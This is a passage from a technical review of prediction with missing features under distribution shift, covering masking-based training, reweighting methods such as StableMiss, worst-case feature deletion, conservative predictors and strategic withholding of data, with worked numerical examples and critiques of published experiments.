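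In the target, the masked model's risk without $X_1$ is 8.91, slightly worse than the reduced predictor's. Masking source records trains a model to handle gaps, but the records still contain the source's relation between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Masking also makes predictions for complete records vulnerable to the shift, because the model uses the same two weights whether or not a feature is missing, and these compromise weights are wrong for complete records. The complete-data predictor was right for every complete record, so covariate shift couldn't harm its predictions for them.

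The lower risk of 6.01 after 10% masking is luck, because that model's slope of 0.33 for $X_2$ happens to be closer to the best slope of 0.5 in this target. In target B, where the best slope is 1/18, the same model would have a risk of 3.32 without $X_1$, compared with 1.98 for the reduced predictor.

### How much to hide, and in what pattern

With a fixed masking rate, some numbers of gaps rarely appear in training. If a model has ten features and each is masked 50% of the time, only one training record in 1,024 stays complete. If the rate is 10%, fewer than one in 100,000 loses seven or more features.

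One remedy is to draw a new rate of hiding features for each training record. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) does this, drawing each rate uniformly between 0 and 1. With ten features, this alone would make every number of gaps from zero to ten equally likely, at 1/11 each. The training procedure also adds an extra 5% probability of hiding all the features and an extra 15% probability of hiding none, so that the model sees enough examples of both extremes.

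The pattern of gaps used in training matters as well as their rate. *Robust Human Trajectory Prediction via Self-Supervised Skeleton Representation Learning* (2026) compares three ways of hiding body joints when training a model to reconstruct a moving skeleton. Hiding joints at random worked well for all three kinds of gap at test time. Hiding whole body parts, or keeping the same joints hidden over time, tended to prepare the model only for that kind of gap. Hiding very few or very many joints in training made the model more sensitive to how many were missing at test time.

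Random masking is therefore a reasonable default when nothing is known about future gaps. If unlabelled target records show the pattern of gaps, fitting the masks to them can work better, as it did on Ouyang and Key's digits.

### A different predictor for each mask

The masked linear model did badly because it had to use the same weights for every mask. If the model also receives the mask, it can change its weights to suit the gaps. With $\xi_j = 1$ when feature $j$ is observed and $\tilde x$ for the record with zeros in its gaps, the best predictor in the regression example is

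$$3\,\xi_2\,\tilde x_1 + (0.1 + 0.9\,\xi_1)\,\tilde x_2 .$$

For a complete record this gives $3X_1 + X_2$. Without $X_1$ it gives $0.1X_2$, and without $X_2$ it gives zero, because $X_1$ alone carries no information about $Y$. If all four masks are equally common, the average source risk is 1.725, compared with 1.95 for the model trained with 50% masking. In the target, the risk on complete records returns to 1. Without $X_1$ it is 8.38, the same as for the reduced predictor.

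The pattern sub-model approach would require a separate model for each of the $2^d$ possible masks of $d$ features. With 50 features there are about $10^{15}$ masks, so nearly all will be absent from any training set. The model therefore has to apply what it learns from some masks to others.

*NeuMiss networks* (2020) describes a network that handles varying patterns of gaps when the label is a linear function of the complete features. If the features are normally distributed and values are missing at random, the best prediction requires the inverse of the covariance matrix of the observed features, which is a different matrix for each mask (pattern of gaps). The network approximates all these inverses with a series, just as $1/s$ equals $1 + (1-s) + (1-s)^2 + \dots$ for $s$ between 0 and 2. Multiplying by the mask at each step removes the missing features from the calculation. The number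 of parameters does not depend on the number of masks.

Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, propose a more general method called StableMiss. One neural network makes the prediction from $\tilde x$, and another takes the mask as its input and outputs the weights of the first:

$$\hat y = g_{\phi_\theta(\xi)}(\tilde x).$$

Training adjusts only $\theta$, the parameters of the second network. For example, when predicting house prices from 16 features, this network learns to turn any of the 65,536 possible masks into a complete set of weights for a small price predictor.

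As in Zhou and colleagues' result, the right predictor for each mask stays the same under a pure missingness shift if the values are missing at random. A model that had learned all these predictors would therefore need no adaptation when the mix of masks changed. But the model's predictions are only checked on masks that appear during training.

### Removing correlations between gaps

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with $Y = X_1 + 2X_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every training record has exactly one of the two features. A network could learn that the weight of $X_2$ is always 2, which is correct. But it could equally well learn the weight

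$$2\xi_2 + 3\xi_1 + 2\xi_1\xi_2,$$

which is also 2 when only $X_2$ is observed. Both versions have a training loss of 5/8. When both features are observed, the second version gives $X_2$ a weight of 7. If the gaps become independent at deployment, so that a quarter of the records are complete, its loss rises to 15/4, while the correct version stays at 5/8.

StableMiss tries to prevent such errors by weighting the training records so that features and gaps appear unrelated. Before fitting the predictor, it chooses record weights $\omega$ that minimise

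$$\sum_{k<l} C_\omega(X_k, X_l) + \sum_{k<l} C_\omega(\xi_k, \xi_l) + \sum_{k,l} C_\omega(X_k, \xi_l) + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\omega)}{\mathrm{mean}(\omega)} .$$

Here $C_\omega$ measures how strongly two variables depend on each other in the weighted data. It compares random cosine transforms of the variables, so it can also detect nonlinear relations. The sum over feature-gap pairs applies only if the gaps depend on observed values. The last term keeps a few records from getting very large weights. The predictor is then fitted to the weighted records.

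These weights don't help in the example that motivates them, because its training data contain no complete records to weight. Like importance weights, they are also unnecessary if there is enough data, every mask occurs in training, and the network can represent the best predictor for each mask. They can help when records are scarce or when the network is too simple to represent all of those predictors.

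### Keeping the relations among features

The best prediction for an incomplete record depends on how its missing features relate to the observed ones. StableMiss tries to remove these relations from the weighted data, which Zhu and Jiang argue in *StableMiss+* is a mistake. Under a pure missingness shift, the relations among features do not change, so a model can safely learn them.

In the regression example, if weights made $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent in the whole population, the best slope for $X_2$ alone would be 1, and its source risk would be 10. StableMiss can't do quite that much harm, because its weights depend only on the observed part of each record. Records that lack $X_1$ and have the same $X_2$ therefore get the same weight, so the best slope for records without $X_1$ is still 0.1. But when a mask is rare, the network relies partly on what it learned from other masks, which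 the weighting may have distorted.

*StableMiss+* therefore removes the correlations among gaps, and between gaps and features, but not those among features. Zhu and Jiang prove that weights of the form

$$\omega(x_o, \xi) = \frac{\prod_j \tilde p(\xi_j)}{p(\xi \mid x_o)}$$

achieve this when values are missing at random, where $\tilde p(\xi_j)$ is any chosen distribution for each gap. Suppose two features are both present in 45% of records and both missing in 45%, while each is missing alone in 5%. To make the gaps independent with a rate of 50%, each mask should have a share of 25%. The two common masks then get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and the two rare ones get 0.25/0.05 = 5. The formula also requires every mask that $\tilde p$ allows to occur in training, so it doesn't help with the two-mask example either.

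In practice the weights have to be learned, by minimising

$$D_\omega + \sum_{k,l} C_\omega(X_k, \xi_l) + \sum_{k<l} C_\omega(\xi_k, \xi_l) + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\omega)}{\mathrm{mean}(\omega)} .$$

To compute $D_\omega$, the method trains a generative model of complete records, uses it to generate new records and masks them at random. $D_\omega$ is the Wasserstein distance between these masked records and the weighted training records, so keeping it small preserves the relations among features. If the gaps are independent of all the features, only the correlations among gaps and the last term are needed.

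### What the experiments show

Both papers use a synthetic dataset with 50 features drawn from a mixture of three normal distributions. The label is a linear function of the features. Five features are always observed, and which of the others are missing depends on those five. The models in the table were trained at a missing level of 50% and tested at other levels. The table shows root mean squared errors, which we calculated by adding each method's published excess error to the error of the best possible predictor.

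| Method | 10% missing in test | 50% missing in test | 90% missing in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 905 | 1,324 | 1,706 |
| StableNet, with mean imputation | 2,161 | 2,067 | 2,494 |
| NeuMiss | 1,619 | 1,617 | 2,386 |
| StableMiss | 1,336 | 1,607 | 2,174 |
| StableMiss+ | 1,314 | 1,602 | 2,160 |

StableNet is designed for shifts in complete features, as are two of the other baselines, DWR and SRDO. The remaining three, Partial VAE, MIWAE and P-BiGAN, are generative models that treat the label as one more missing value. All five of these other baselines had larger errors than StableMiss at these levels.

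StableMiss has 17% less error than NeuMiss when the test records have far fewer gaps than the training records, but almost no advantage when both have the same level of gaps. Keeping the relations among features reduces the error by less than another 2%. The test gaps also differ less from the training gaps than the stated levels suggest, because only 80% of the records in each dataset have the stated level and the rest are spread over the other eight levels.

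Zhu and colleagues also tested versions of StableMiss that removed only some of the correlations. With a 10% missing rate in training, the gap to the best possible predictor was on average 55% smaller when all the correlations were removed than with the best partial version. Zhu and Jiang found that ignoring the correlations among features was worse than removing them. At a 10% missing rate, the gap was 601 when the weights were chosen without regard to the correlations, 431 when they were chosen to remove them and 409 when they were chosen to preserve them. Zhu and Jiang's explanation is that weights chosen for another purpose can accidentally change the relations among features and mislead the model.

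Neither paper compares its method with a network that receives the mask and trains with random masking, which is the obvious simple alternative.

The published figures also contain patterns that separate experiments should not produce. For all seven baselines and all nine missing levels, the gap on completing images of handwritten digits is between 0.924 and 0.926 times the gap on predicting house prices in King County, Washington. In four different synthetic set-ups with 50% missing in training and test, MIWAE's and StableNet's errors are 50 below Partial VAE's, P-BiGAN's is 80 below, SRDO's is 50 above and DWR's is 100 above, each to within one unit. The paper doesn't explain either pattern, and *StableMiss+* reuses the baseline figures. Until another group reproduces these experiments, the size of any advantage over the baselines is uncertain.

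The one test with natural gaps used hourly traffic speeds from 1,343 roads in Chengdu, China, in 2018. The share of missing values fell from 37% in the first half of the year, used for training, to 23% in the second half. The root mean squared error was 13.97 km/h for StableNet, 11.84 for StableMiss and 10.62 for StableMiss+. The researchers could score predictions only for recorded speeds, so the errors on the missing ones are unknown.

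### The assumption that the population stays the same

StableMiss and StableMiss+ assume that complete features and labels have the same joint distribution in training and deployment. For the Chengdu data, Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that the road network barely changed during the year.

Without the assumption, the right prediction for a given mask can change. In the regression example, even a perfect version of either method would keep the outdated slope of 0.1 for records without $X_1$. These methods therefore handle the missingness shift but not the change in $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ that makes the joint problem difficult.

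Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, also assume a fixed joint distribution, but they do not require values to be missing at random. Their method adds random gaps to the training records and minimises the sum of three losses:

- the prediction error on the records with their original gaps;
- the prediction error after the extra masking;
- the disagreement between the prediction after the extra masking and the label that the model predicts without it, counted only where the latter prediction is confident.

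Lee and colleagues state that the extra masking covers every pattern that could occur at test time, as long as the original gaps are partly random. The example with two masks contradicts this, because hiding more values never produces a complete record.

A method that can run without an assumption about why values are missing may still need one to predict correctly. In the earlier emergency department example, 10% of patients have a brain injury, but 44% of those with a blank medication list do. If a team hides half of the remaining lists at random, 85 of the 580 patients with blanks are injured, and the model learns a risk of about 15% for a blank. That is much closer to the correct 10% for a hospital where blanks are random. But for a hospital where patients leave the list blank for the same reasons as before, the correct risk is still 44%, and the extra masking has made the model's estimate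 far too low.

### A survival model tested on a narrower gene panel

Yavuz and colleagues tested random masking on data from hospitals that differ in both their patients and their gene panels. Their model, SHIFT, turns each mutation into a code and combines the codes with a transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each input. The mask excludes mutations with missing data from this step, so the model doesn't need to impute them.

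In training, the method hides a random number of features in each patient's record, from none to half of them. The lung cancer model was developed on 470 patients whose records cover all 197 mutations. Records in the US cohort of 102 patients mentioned earlier cover only 22 of them, so 89% of the inputs are missing.

The researchers measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of survival. Random ranking scores 0.5. They trained five versions of each model on different parts of the development data. The table gives the average score of the five versions and the score of their combined predictions.

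| Method | Development cohort, held-out patients | US cohort, average | US cohort, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, mean imputation | 0.471 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| Random survival forest, mean imputation | 0.468 | 0.554 | 0.553 |
| DeepSurv, mean imputation | 0.453 | 0.558 | 0.551 |
| Best model trained on the 22 shared mutations | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.528 |
| SHIFT without masking | 0.488 | 0.510 | 0.555 |
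| SHIFT with masking | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.570 |

SHIFT does better with masking than without it, and better than the models restricted to the shared mutations. But three older methods with mean imputation have higher average scores than SHIFT, and Cox regression matches SHIFT's combined score.

All of these scores are close to chance. Even if the researchers knew when each of the 102 patients died, the scores of random rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.034, and incomplete follow-up makes it larger. SHIFT's average of 0.537 is about one standard deviation above 0.5, and 0.570 is about two. The models also ranked patients poorly in the development cohort, where every mutation was available. They had so little signal to begin with that the experiment can't show how well a method works when most of that signal is lost.

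The results also depend on the maximum share of hidden features, which Yavuz and colleagues chose using the external cohorts. They set it at one half because that gave the most consistent results across cohorts. A quarter would have done very slightly better on the held-out lung cancer patients alone, and the combined score in the US cohort would then have been 0.559.

When training can hide at most half of the mutations, it never hides more than 98, but the US cohort lacks 175. Removing this limit lowered the combined score to 0.536. One possible reason is that the US laboratory always measures the same 22 mutations, and random masking will almost never leave exactly that set visible. Yavuz and colleagues acknowledge that real panels may follow fixed patterns like this.

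Masking also helped somewhat in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The average C-index rose from 0.539 to 0.553 in one external cohort and from 0.493 to 0.531 in another, but fell from 0.549 to 0.533 on held-out patients from the development cohort. Every cohort in these tests had all 36 features, so the gains must come from masking's effect as a regulariser.

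## Can planning for the worst case protect against missing or withheld features?

Random masking prepares a model for gaps on average. A team that wants to avoid a few very bad outcomes can instead define a set $\mathcal Q$ of target distributions that the model might meet, and choose the predictor $h$ whose worst risk over that set is lowest:

$$\min_h \max_{Q \in \mathcal Q} E_Q\big[\ell(h(x_o), y)\big],$$

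where $\ell$ is the loss on one record. This is minimax training. If the real target is in the set, its risk can't exceed the worst value that the team has already calculated. If the target is outside the set, the guarantee says nothing. The methods below put quite different things in the set, and only some of them cover a change in $p(x_m \mid x_o)$.

### Two safe choices in the running example

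Targets A and B in the regression example have identical unlabelled records, but their best slopes for $X_2$ are 0.5 and 1/18. A team that can't tell which target it has must still choose a slope.

It could minimise either the worst risk or the worst *regret*, where regret is a slope's risk minus the risk of the best slope for that target. Since $X_2$ has a variance of 18 in both targets, the regret is 18 times the squared distance from the best slope. The worst regret is therefore lowest at a slope of 5/18, halfway between the two best slopes.

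| Slope | Risk in A | Risk in B | Worst regret | Risk in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/18, best for B | 9.06 | 1.94 | 3.56 | 1.92 |
| 0.1, fitted to the source | 8.38 | 1.98 | 2.88 | 1.9 |
| 5/18, lowest worst regret | 6.39 | 2.83 | 0.89 | 2.22 |
| 0.5, lowest worst risk | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.56 | 3.5 |

Critics of minimax training call it over-cautious, and the last row supports this criticism. A slope of 0.5 has a higher worst-case regret than the unadapted slope. If the team also keeps using the model on the source population, the model's risk there rises from 1.9 to 3.5. A team that gave target A a probability of $p$ would minimise its expected risk with the slope $0.5p + (1-p)/18$, which equals the minimax slope of 0.5 only if the team is certain to face A, the worse target ($p = 1$).

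The reply is that a slope of 0.5 protects against much more than these two targets. If $X_1$ and $e$ are independent and $e$ has variance $V$ in the target, the risk of slope $s$ is

$$1 + (1-s)^2\,V + s^2\,(18 - V).$$

At $s = 0.5$, $V$ cancels out, so the risk is 5.5 however the variance divides between $X_1$ and $e$. Every other slope has a higher risk for some division. If the team has to guarantee a maximum error, it can promise a risk of 5.5 without estimating any probabilities. When every division is possible, 0.5 also has the lowest worst-case regret, 4.5.

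The answer changes again if the set is larger, for example if the team knows that $X_1$ has variance 1 but allows any correlation with $X_2$. The safest slope is then 1, which is the same as setting $X_1$ to zero, and its risk is 10 whatever the correlation. In target A, that is no better than predicting the mean for everyone.

With better information, planning for the worst case sacrifices less accuracy. If a survey puts the variance of $X_1$ between 1.2 and 1.4, and $X_1$ and $e$ are independent, the best slope is between 0.3 and 0.4. A slope of 0.35 then has a regret of at most 0.045. *RIFLE* (Baharlouei, Ogudu et al., 2021) builds a set of this kind when training records have gaps. It estimates the average product of each pair of variables from the records that contain both, and resamples those records to get an interval for it. It then minimises the worst loss over all distributions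 that fit the intervals. But if a feature is missing from every target record, the intervals involving it would have to come from another source.

### An adversary that deletes features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a classifier against an adversary that deletes $K$ features from every record. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, the classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, and deleted features become zero. The hinge loss is zero when $y\,w\cdot x$, called the margin, is at least 1, and it grows as the margin falls below 1. The worst-case version is

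$$h(w; x, y) = \max_{\alpha \in \{0,1\}^d,\; \sum_j \alpha_j = K} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w \cdot (x \circ (1-\alpha))\big),$$

where $\alpha_j = 1$ if the adversary deletes feature $j$ and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. Training minimises $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus a constant times the sum of these losses. This is a support vector machine (SVM) with a harsher loss.

For fixed weights, the adversary's best move is to delete the $K$ features with the largest contributions $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$. Suppose four features contribute 1.5, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, so the margin is 2.3 and the ordinary loss is zero. With $K = 1$, the adversary deletes the first feature, the margin falls to 0.8, and the loss is 0.2. If the contributions were 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, the margin would also start at 2.3, but it would fall only to 1.6 and the loss would stay at zero. Training therefore favours weights that spread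 the evidence over many features.

The best deletion changes whenever the weights change, which makes the problem awkward to solve directly. Globerson and Roweis first let each $\alpha_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, which doesn't alter the optimum. They then replace the adversary's maximisation with an equivalent minimisation:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1,\; \sum_j \alpha_j = K} \sum_j \alpha_j c_j \;=\; \min_{z,\; v \ge 0,\; z + v_j \ge c_j} \Big(Kz + \sum_j v_j\Big).$$

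In the example, $z = 0.6$ and $v_1 = 0.9$ add up to 1.5, the contribution of the deleted feature. Because only minimisations remain, a standard solver can find the weights, $z$ and $v$ together by solving a single quadratic program. The number of variables grows with the number of records times the number of features, so the method is practical up to roughly a thousand records and a thousand features. A later chapter by Globerson, Teo and colleagues in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) describes a faster solver, which approximates the loss from below with a growing number of linear functions and usually converges within a few hundred steps.

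This adversary can delete different features from different records. When a feature is missing from every record, a more suitable adversary is one that must delete the same features from all of them. Globerson and Roweis consider that version and find it less pessimistic but harder to solve, because they know of no efficient way to find the worst set of features to delete. Trying every choice of 10 features out of 57 would require checking about 43 billion sets.

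The experiments delete features at random, so they don't test the method against the adversary it was built for. In one, classifiers trained on 50 images of each digit learned to distinguish pairs of similar handwritten digits. As the number of pixels deleted from the test images rose to 150 of 784, the robust classifier's error increased less than the SVM's. The best $K$, chosen using validation images with the same number of missing pixels, was well below that number. It was about 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing. Random deletion mostly removes pixels that matter little, rather than the most useful ones, which an adversary would delete.

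With 50 training emails from a spam dataset, the robust classifier beat the SVM even when no words were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest the SVM may have overfitted. If so, part of the robust classifier's benefit comes from ordinary regularisation.

Van der Maaten and colleagues compared this worst-case method with random masking on all ten digits, using 60,000 training images. Logistic regression trained for average-case deletion had a lower error than the worst-case method at every deletion rate. The difference in losses probably doesn't explain the result, because the worst-case method uses the hinge loss, which did better than the logistic loss when neither had any protection. The worst-case method improved only modestly on an ordinary hinge-loss classifier. The test pixels again disappeared at random, which favours the average-case method, so the comparison is good evidence about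 broken sensors but not about an opponent who picks the features.

The regression example shows that protecting a model against deletion can increase its risk on complete records. Suppose a linear model must use fixed weights, and an adversary can remove either feature from all the source records. Without $X_2$, no model can have a risk below 2, which is also the risk of always predicting the mean. The lowest worst-case risk is therefore 2, and a model can achieve it only with a weight of zero on $X_1$. That model has a risk of at least 1.9 on complete records, compared with 1 for the complete-data predictor.

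A model with separate weights for each mask avoids this cost, but neither model is protected against a change in $p(x_m \mid x_o)$.

### Extreme values of the missing feature

A reduced predictor can have a low average error and still fail badly when the value it can't see is extreme. Liu, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing*, combine two linear predictors to limit this. Their "optimistic" predictor is the ordinary reduced predictor, whose errors are uncorrelated with the observed features. The errors of their "conservative" predictor are uncorrelated with the missing features instead:

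$$E\big[x_m\,(y - w^\top x_o)\big] = 0.$$

If several sets of weights satisfy this, the method takes the one with the lowest mean squared error.

In the regression example, $X_1$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in the source but has a covariance of −3 with $X_2$, so the only conservative slope is 0. With that slope, the error is $e + \nu$ and the risk is 2 however extreme $X_1$ is. With a slope of 0.1, the risk at a given value $x_1$ is $1.81 + 0.09x_1^2$, which is slightly below 2 for ordinary values but reaches 4.06 at $x_1 = 5$.

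The combined predictor uses the weights

$$w(x_o) = \big(1 - \pi(x_o)\big)\,w_{\text{optimistic}} + \pi(x_o)\,w_{\text{conservative}},$$

where $\pi(x_o)$ is the estimated probability that the missing value is an outlier. For a single missing feature, an outlier is a value more than $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ standard deviations from the mean. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations. The team estimates $\pi$ in three steps:

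1. It imputes the missing feature from the observed ones by linear regression.
2. It measures how many standard deviations the imputed value is from the mean.
3. It fits a logistic regression on source records, where the real value is known, to convert this distance into a probability.

The rule can therefore react only to outliers that leave some trace in the observed features.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three observed features and one heavy-tailed missing feature. With 1,000 training records, the combined predictor reduced the squared error for outliers by 71% and increased it for other records by 30%, compared with the ordinary reduced predictor. The conservative predictor alone reduced the error for outliers by 87% but doubled it for the other records.

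The 10% in the definition is only an upper limit on how common outliers are. In the simulated distribution, about 1.2% of values are outliers, so nearly 99% of records have 30% more error, an increase the paper describes as small, in order to protect the rest. This tradeoff makes sense if large errors are disproportionately harmful.

The drawbacks were much smaller in a test on air pollution. Liu and colleagues predicted a day's average level of nitrogen oxides from earlier days' measurements, with the same day's ozone level as the missing feature. They trained on seven years of data and tested on the next three. Using the previous 28 days and a looser definition of outliers ($\alpha = 30\%$), the combined predictor reduced error by 11.4% on outlier days and raised it by 0.4% on other days.

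The conservative predictor also protects against distribution shift when only the distribution of $X_1$ changes, as in target B. Its slope is 0, so its risk stays at 2 whatever the new variance of $X_1$ is. In target A, where the change is in $e$, its risk is 10. The switching rule also makes things worse in target A. It moves the slope from 0.1 towards 0 when $X_2$ is large, on the assumption that $X_1$ is extreme, but the best slope there is 0.5.

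### Shifts in a variable that nobody recorded

Srivastava and colleagues plan for changes in a variable that is missing from both the training data and the target data. In their heart disease example, the missing variable is smoking and the target is a clinic full of former smokers. They assume that the label depends on the observed features and smoking in the same way everywhere, and they train for the worst case over all subpopulations of the training data above a minimum size. The result depends heavily on what information can be used to select the worst-case subpopulation.

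Suppose a group of people share the same observed features, and 20% of them smoke. The disease affects 30% of the smokers and 5% of the others, so the overall rate is 10%. The table shows the highest disease rate the adversary can produce. Under squared error, that rate is also the minimax prediction for everyone in the group.

| What the adversary can select on | Subpopulation of at least half | Subpopulation of at least a fifth |
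|---|---|---|
| Observed features only | 10% | 10% |
| Observed features and smoking | 15% | 30% |
| Observed features and the disease itself | 20% | 50% |

The first adversary is too weak because it can't produce a clinic of smokers. The third is too strong because it can select sick people directly, which makes the prediction useless if the subpopulation is small enough. The second allows the kind of shift that might really happen, but planning for it still produces cautious predictions. A team that allows for subpopulations as small as a fifth will predict 30% for everyone in the group, three times the average rate.

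Srivastava and colleagues ask crowdworkers to supply the unrecorded variable. The crowdworkers see a training record with its label and suggest an additional reason for that label in their own words. Software turns these explanations into vectors, and the method assumes that records with similar features and similar explanations have similar expected losses. Without this assumption, the adversary could select individual records with high losses, which would be almost the same as selecting on the label. The finished model uses only the observed features, so nobody has to annotate records at deployment.

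In one test, 10% of the training digits were upside down and another 10% were partly erased, while all the test digits were upside down. Ordinary logistic regression was right 43% of the time. The robust version reached 48% with crowdworkers' annotations and 52% with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the annotations between images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from what people wrote.

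In another test, models predicted whether police stops in New York led to an arrest. The training stops were 80% from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn, and the test stops were all from Brooklyn. Annotations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%. The crowdworkers could hardly have guessed the borough, but they mentioned drugs, racism and other factors that might vary with it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the annotations carry information about location, because adding words from the annotations to the observed features raised the accuracy of guessing the borough from 61.3% to 64.8%. However, adding the arrest label instead raised it to 65.9%. The crowdworkers had seen that label, so their annotations may have added little information about location beyond what the label already provided.

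If the source records the missing feature, as in the regression example, a team can use the real values instead of annotations. But the guarantee covers only subpopulations of the source, which excludes both target A and target B. In target A, the standard deviation of $e$ is three times what it is in the source, so extreme values of $e$ are far more common than in any source subpopulation above a fixed minimum size.

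### Trusting some features more than others

Importance weighting can lead to confident predictions in regions where the source has few records. *Robust covariate-shift prediction* tries to avoid this by having an adversary choose the labels. The adversary can pick any $p(y \mid x)$ that reproduces certain averages from the labelled source data, and the predictor minimises its worst log loss on the target inputs. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, give the solution as

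$$\hat p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\;\theta \cdot \phi(x, y)\right),$$

where $\phi$ contains the statistics that the adversary must match and $\theta$ their fitted weights. The density ratio is the inverse of the importance weight. Where the source has few records relative to the target, the exponent is close to zero and every label gets nearly the same probability. With two classes and log-odds of 2, for instance, the prediction is 88% if the ratio is 1 but only 55% if the ratio is 0.1.

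With many features, planning for the worst case becomes too cautious. If ten independent features each have a ratio of 0.8, the joint ratio is about 0.11, and the model comes close to guessing even though no single feature has changed much.

Liu and Ziebart therefore divide the inputs into *views*, subsets of the features. If the team trusts a view to carry over to the target, the method multiplies that view's contribution to the exponent by the ratio for that view alone, $p_S(x_v)/p_T(x_v)$. The other views keep the joint ratio. Suppose two independent features each contribute 1 to the log-odds. The first has a ratio of 0.1, and the second hasn't changed, so its ratio is 1. The plain robust method multiplies both contributions by 0.1 and predicts 55%. If the team trusts the second feature, the log-odds are 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and the prediction is 75%.

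In their most relevant test, Liu and Ziebart classified news documents into six categories using versions in two languages. One language was the same in training and test while the other changed, for example from English and French to German and French. Over four such pairs, their method's log loss was 1.69 to 1.96 with views and 2.38 to 2.54 without them. Logistic regression had losses of 6.53 to 12.72, and importance weighting 6.15 to 10.39. If the losses are in bits, guessing uniformly among six categories gives 2.58, which fits their remark that the method without views was close to random.

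Both robust methods avoided confident mistakes, but only the version with views learned much. The experiment is close to the joint problem, because the English features disappear and unfamiliar German ones replace them. The paper doesn't test the obvious alternative, a reduced predictor trained only on the shared language.

The protection also depends on estimating the density ratio well. On a spam dataset, the plain robust method had a log loss of 1.80 bits, worse than the 1 bit from guessing between two classes. The version with views had a log loss of 0.85. Even with exact ratios, the method assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same for the inputs it receives. In the regression example, it would protect against values of $X_2$ that are rare in the source, but not against the change in what a given $X_2$ implies about $y$.

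| Method | What the method allows to change | Protection when $p(x_m \mid x_o)$ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case deletion (Globerson and Roweis) | Which $K$ features each record loses | None |
| Conservative predictor (Liu and colleagues) | How extreme the missing feature is | If only the distribution of $x_m$ changes, as in target B |
| Unrecorded variables (Srivastava and colleagues) | The mix of observed and unrecorded variables | If the target is a large enough subpopulation of the source |
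| Robust prediction with views (Liu and Ziebart) | The distribution of the observed inputs | None |

### People who choose what to reveal

In the cases so far, the predictor has not affected which values go missing. When people decide what to disclose, the predictor itself can cause a missingness shift.

In a hypothetical lending example, half of 100 applicants have a good payment history and default at a rate of 5%. The other half have a poor history and default at a rate of 25%. In the training data, the history is missing for a random 20% of each group, so applicants with a missing history default at a rate of 15%. The lender approves anyone whose predicted rate is 15% or less, so it approves applicants with a missing history but rejects those with a recorded poor history.

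Once applicants learn this, the 40 whose poor history would have been visible leave the field blank. The blanks now come from 10 applicants with a good history and 50 with a poor one. Of these 60 applicants, 21.7% default, but the model still predicts 15%.

Globerson and Roweis had spammers in mind, who also respond to the filter they face. The later chapter in *Dataset Shift* concedes that spammers may not know the filter's details, which would make them weaker than the model's adversary, but argues that a classifier prepared for the worst deletion is prepared for any other. Applicants are also weaker than that adversary, because none would hide their own good history, whereas the adversary would delete it to make the classifier reject a good applicant. A lender that plans only for what applicants would actually hide can give up less accuracy.

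Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) do this in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*. They call a classifier truthful if nobody can get a better decision by withholding something. In symbols,

$$f(x) \ge f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ is } x \text{ with some values removed},$$

where 1 means approval and 0 rejection. The lender's rule breaks this condition because it approves a blank and rejects a poor history. A truthful lender has to treat the two alike or reject the blank. If it rejects both, applicants with a poor history gain nothing by hiding it, but the 10 applicants whose good history is missing by accident are also rejected.

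The paper offers three ways to find a truthful classifier. The first decides whether to accept each possible record by solving a minimum-cut problem on a network of records. This gives the most accurate truthful classifier if the team knows the true distribution, but can overfit when the team has only a sample. The second combines several classifiers that each require certain features, and accepts an applicant if any of them does, so disclosing more can only add chances of acceptance. The third is a form of logistic regression in which withholding a feature never raises the score. A model has this property if, for example, all its weights are positive or zero and it treats a blank as the lowest possible value.

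A truthful classifier stays truthful when the population shifts, because truthfulness depends only on its outputs, but it may not stay accurate. Suppose the lender expands to a region where many people have never borrowed, and 90% of applicants with a blank history would be as reliable as those with a good one. Only 7% of the applicants with a blank history would default, but the lender would reject them all. It would also see no strategic behaviour that might alert it to the problem.

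Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) have almost the opposite aim in *I Prefer Not to Say*. They study services such as insurance where people can choose to share extra personal data, and argue that declining to share should not count as information about a person. The model may use the extra data of those who consent, but for everyone else it should predict as if it had only the basic features and no record that they had declined.

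Suppose 100 drivers have the same basic features and half of them share data from a tracking device. In a year, 4% of the drivers who share data have an accident, compared with 12% of those who don't share. An ordinary model with a missing-data indicator predicts 12% for drivers who don't share, while the protected model predicts 8%, the average for all 100. To train the protected model, a team can add a copy of each sharing driver's record with the tracking data removed, so that the incomplete records cover all 100 drivers. Leemann and colleagues prove that their solution has the lowest loss of any model that meets the requirement, and that training on the augmented data converges to it.

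With these figures, the protection would lead the insurer to expect six accidents among the 100 drivers when eight will occur. It also gives drivers a reason to withhold their tracking data if sharing it would raise their prediction above 8%. When the model outputs a score, the two guarantees are generally incompatible. Truthfulness requires that withholding a value never lead to a better prediction than sharing it, but protected consent gives people who withhold the average prediction, which is better than some of them would get by sharing.

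A population shift affects the consent guarantee much as it affects truthfulness. The prediction still doesn't depend on the decision not to share, but if drivers with the same basic features have more accidents in a new region, the prediction of 8% is too low. The proofs of lowest loss and convergence apply to the distribution that produced the training data.

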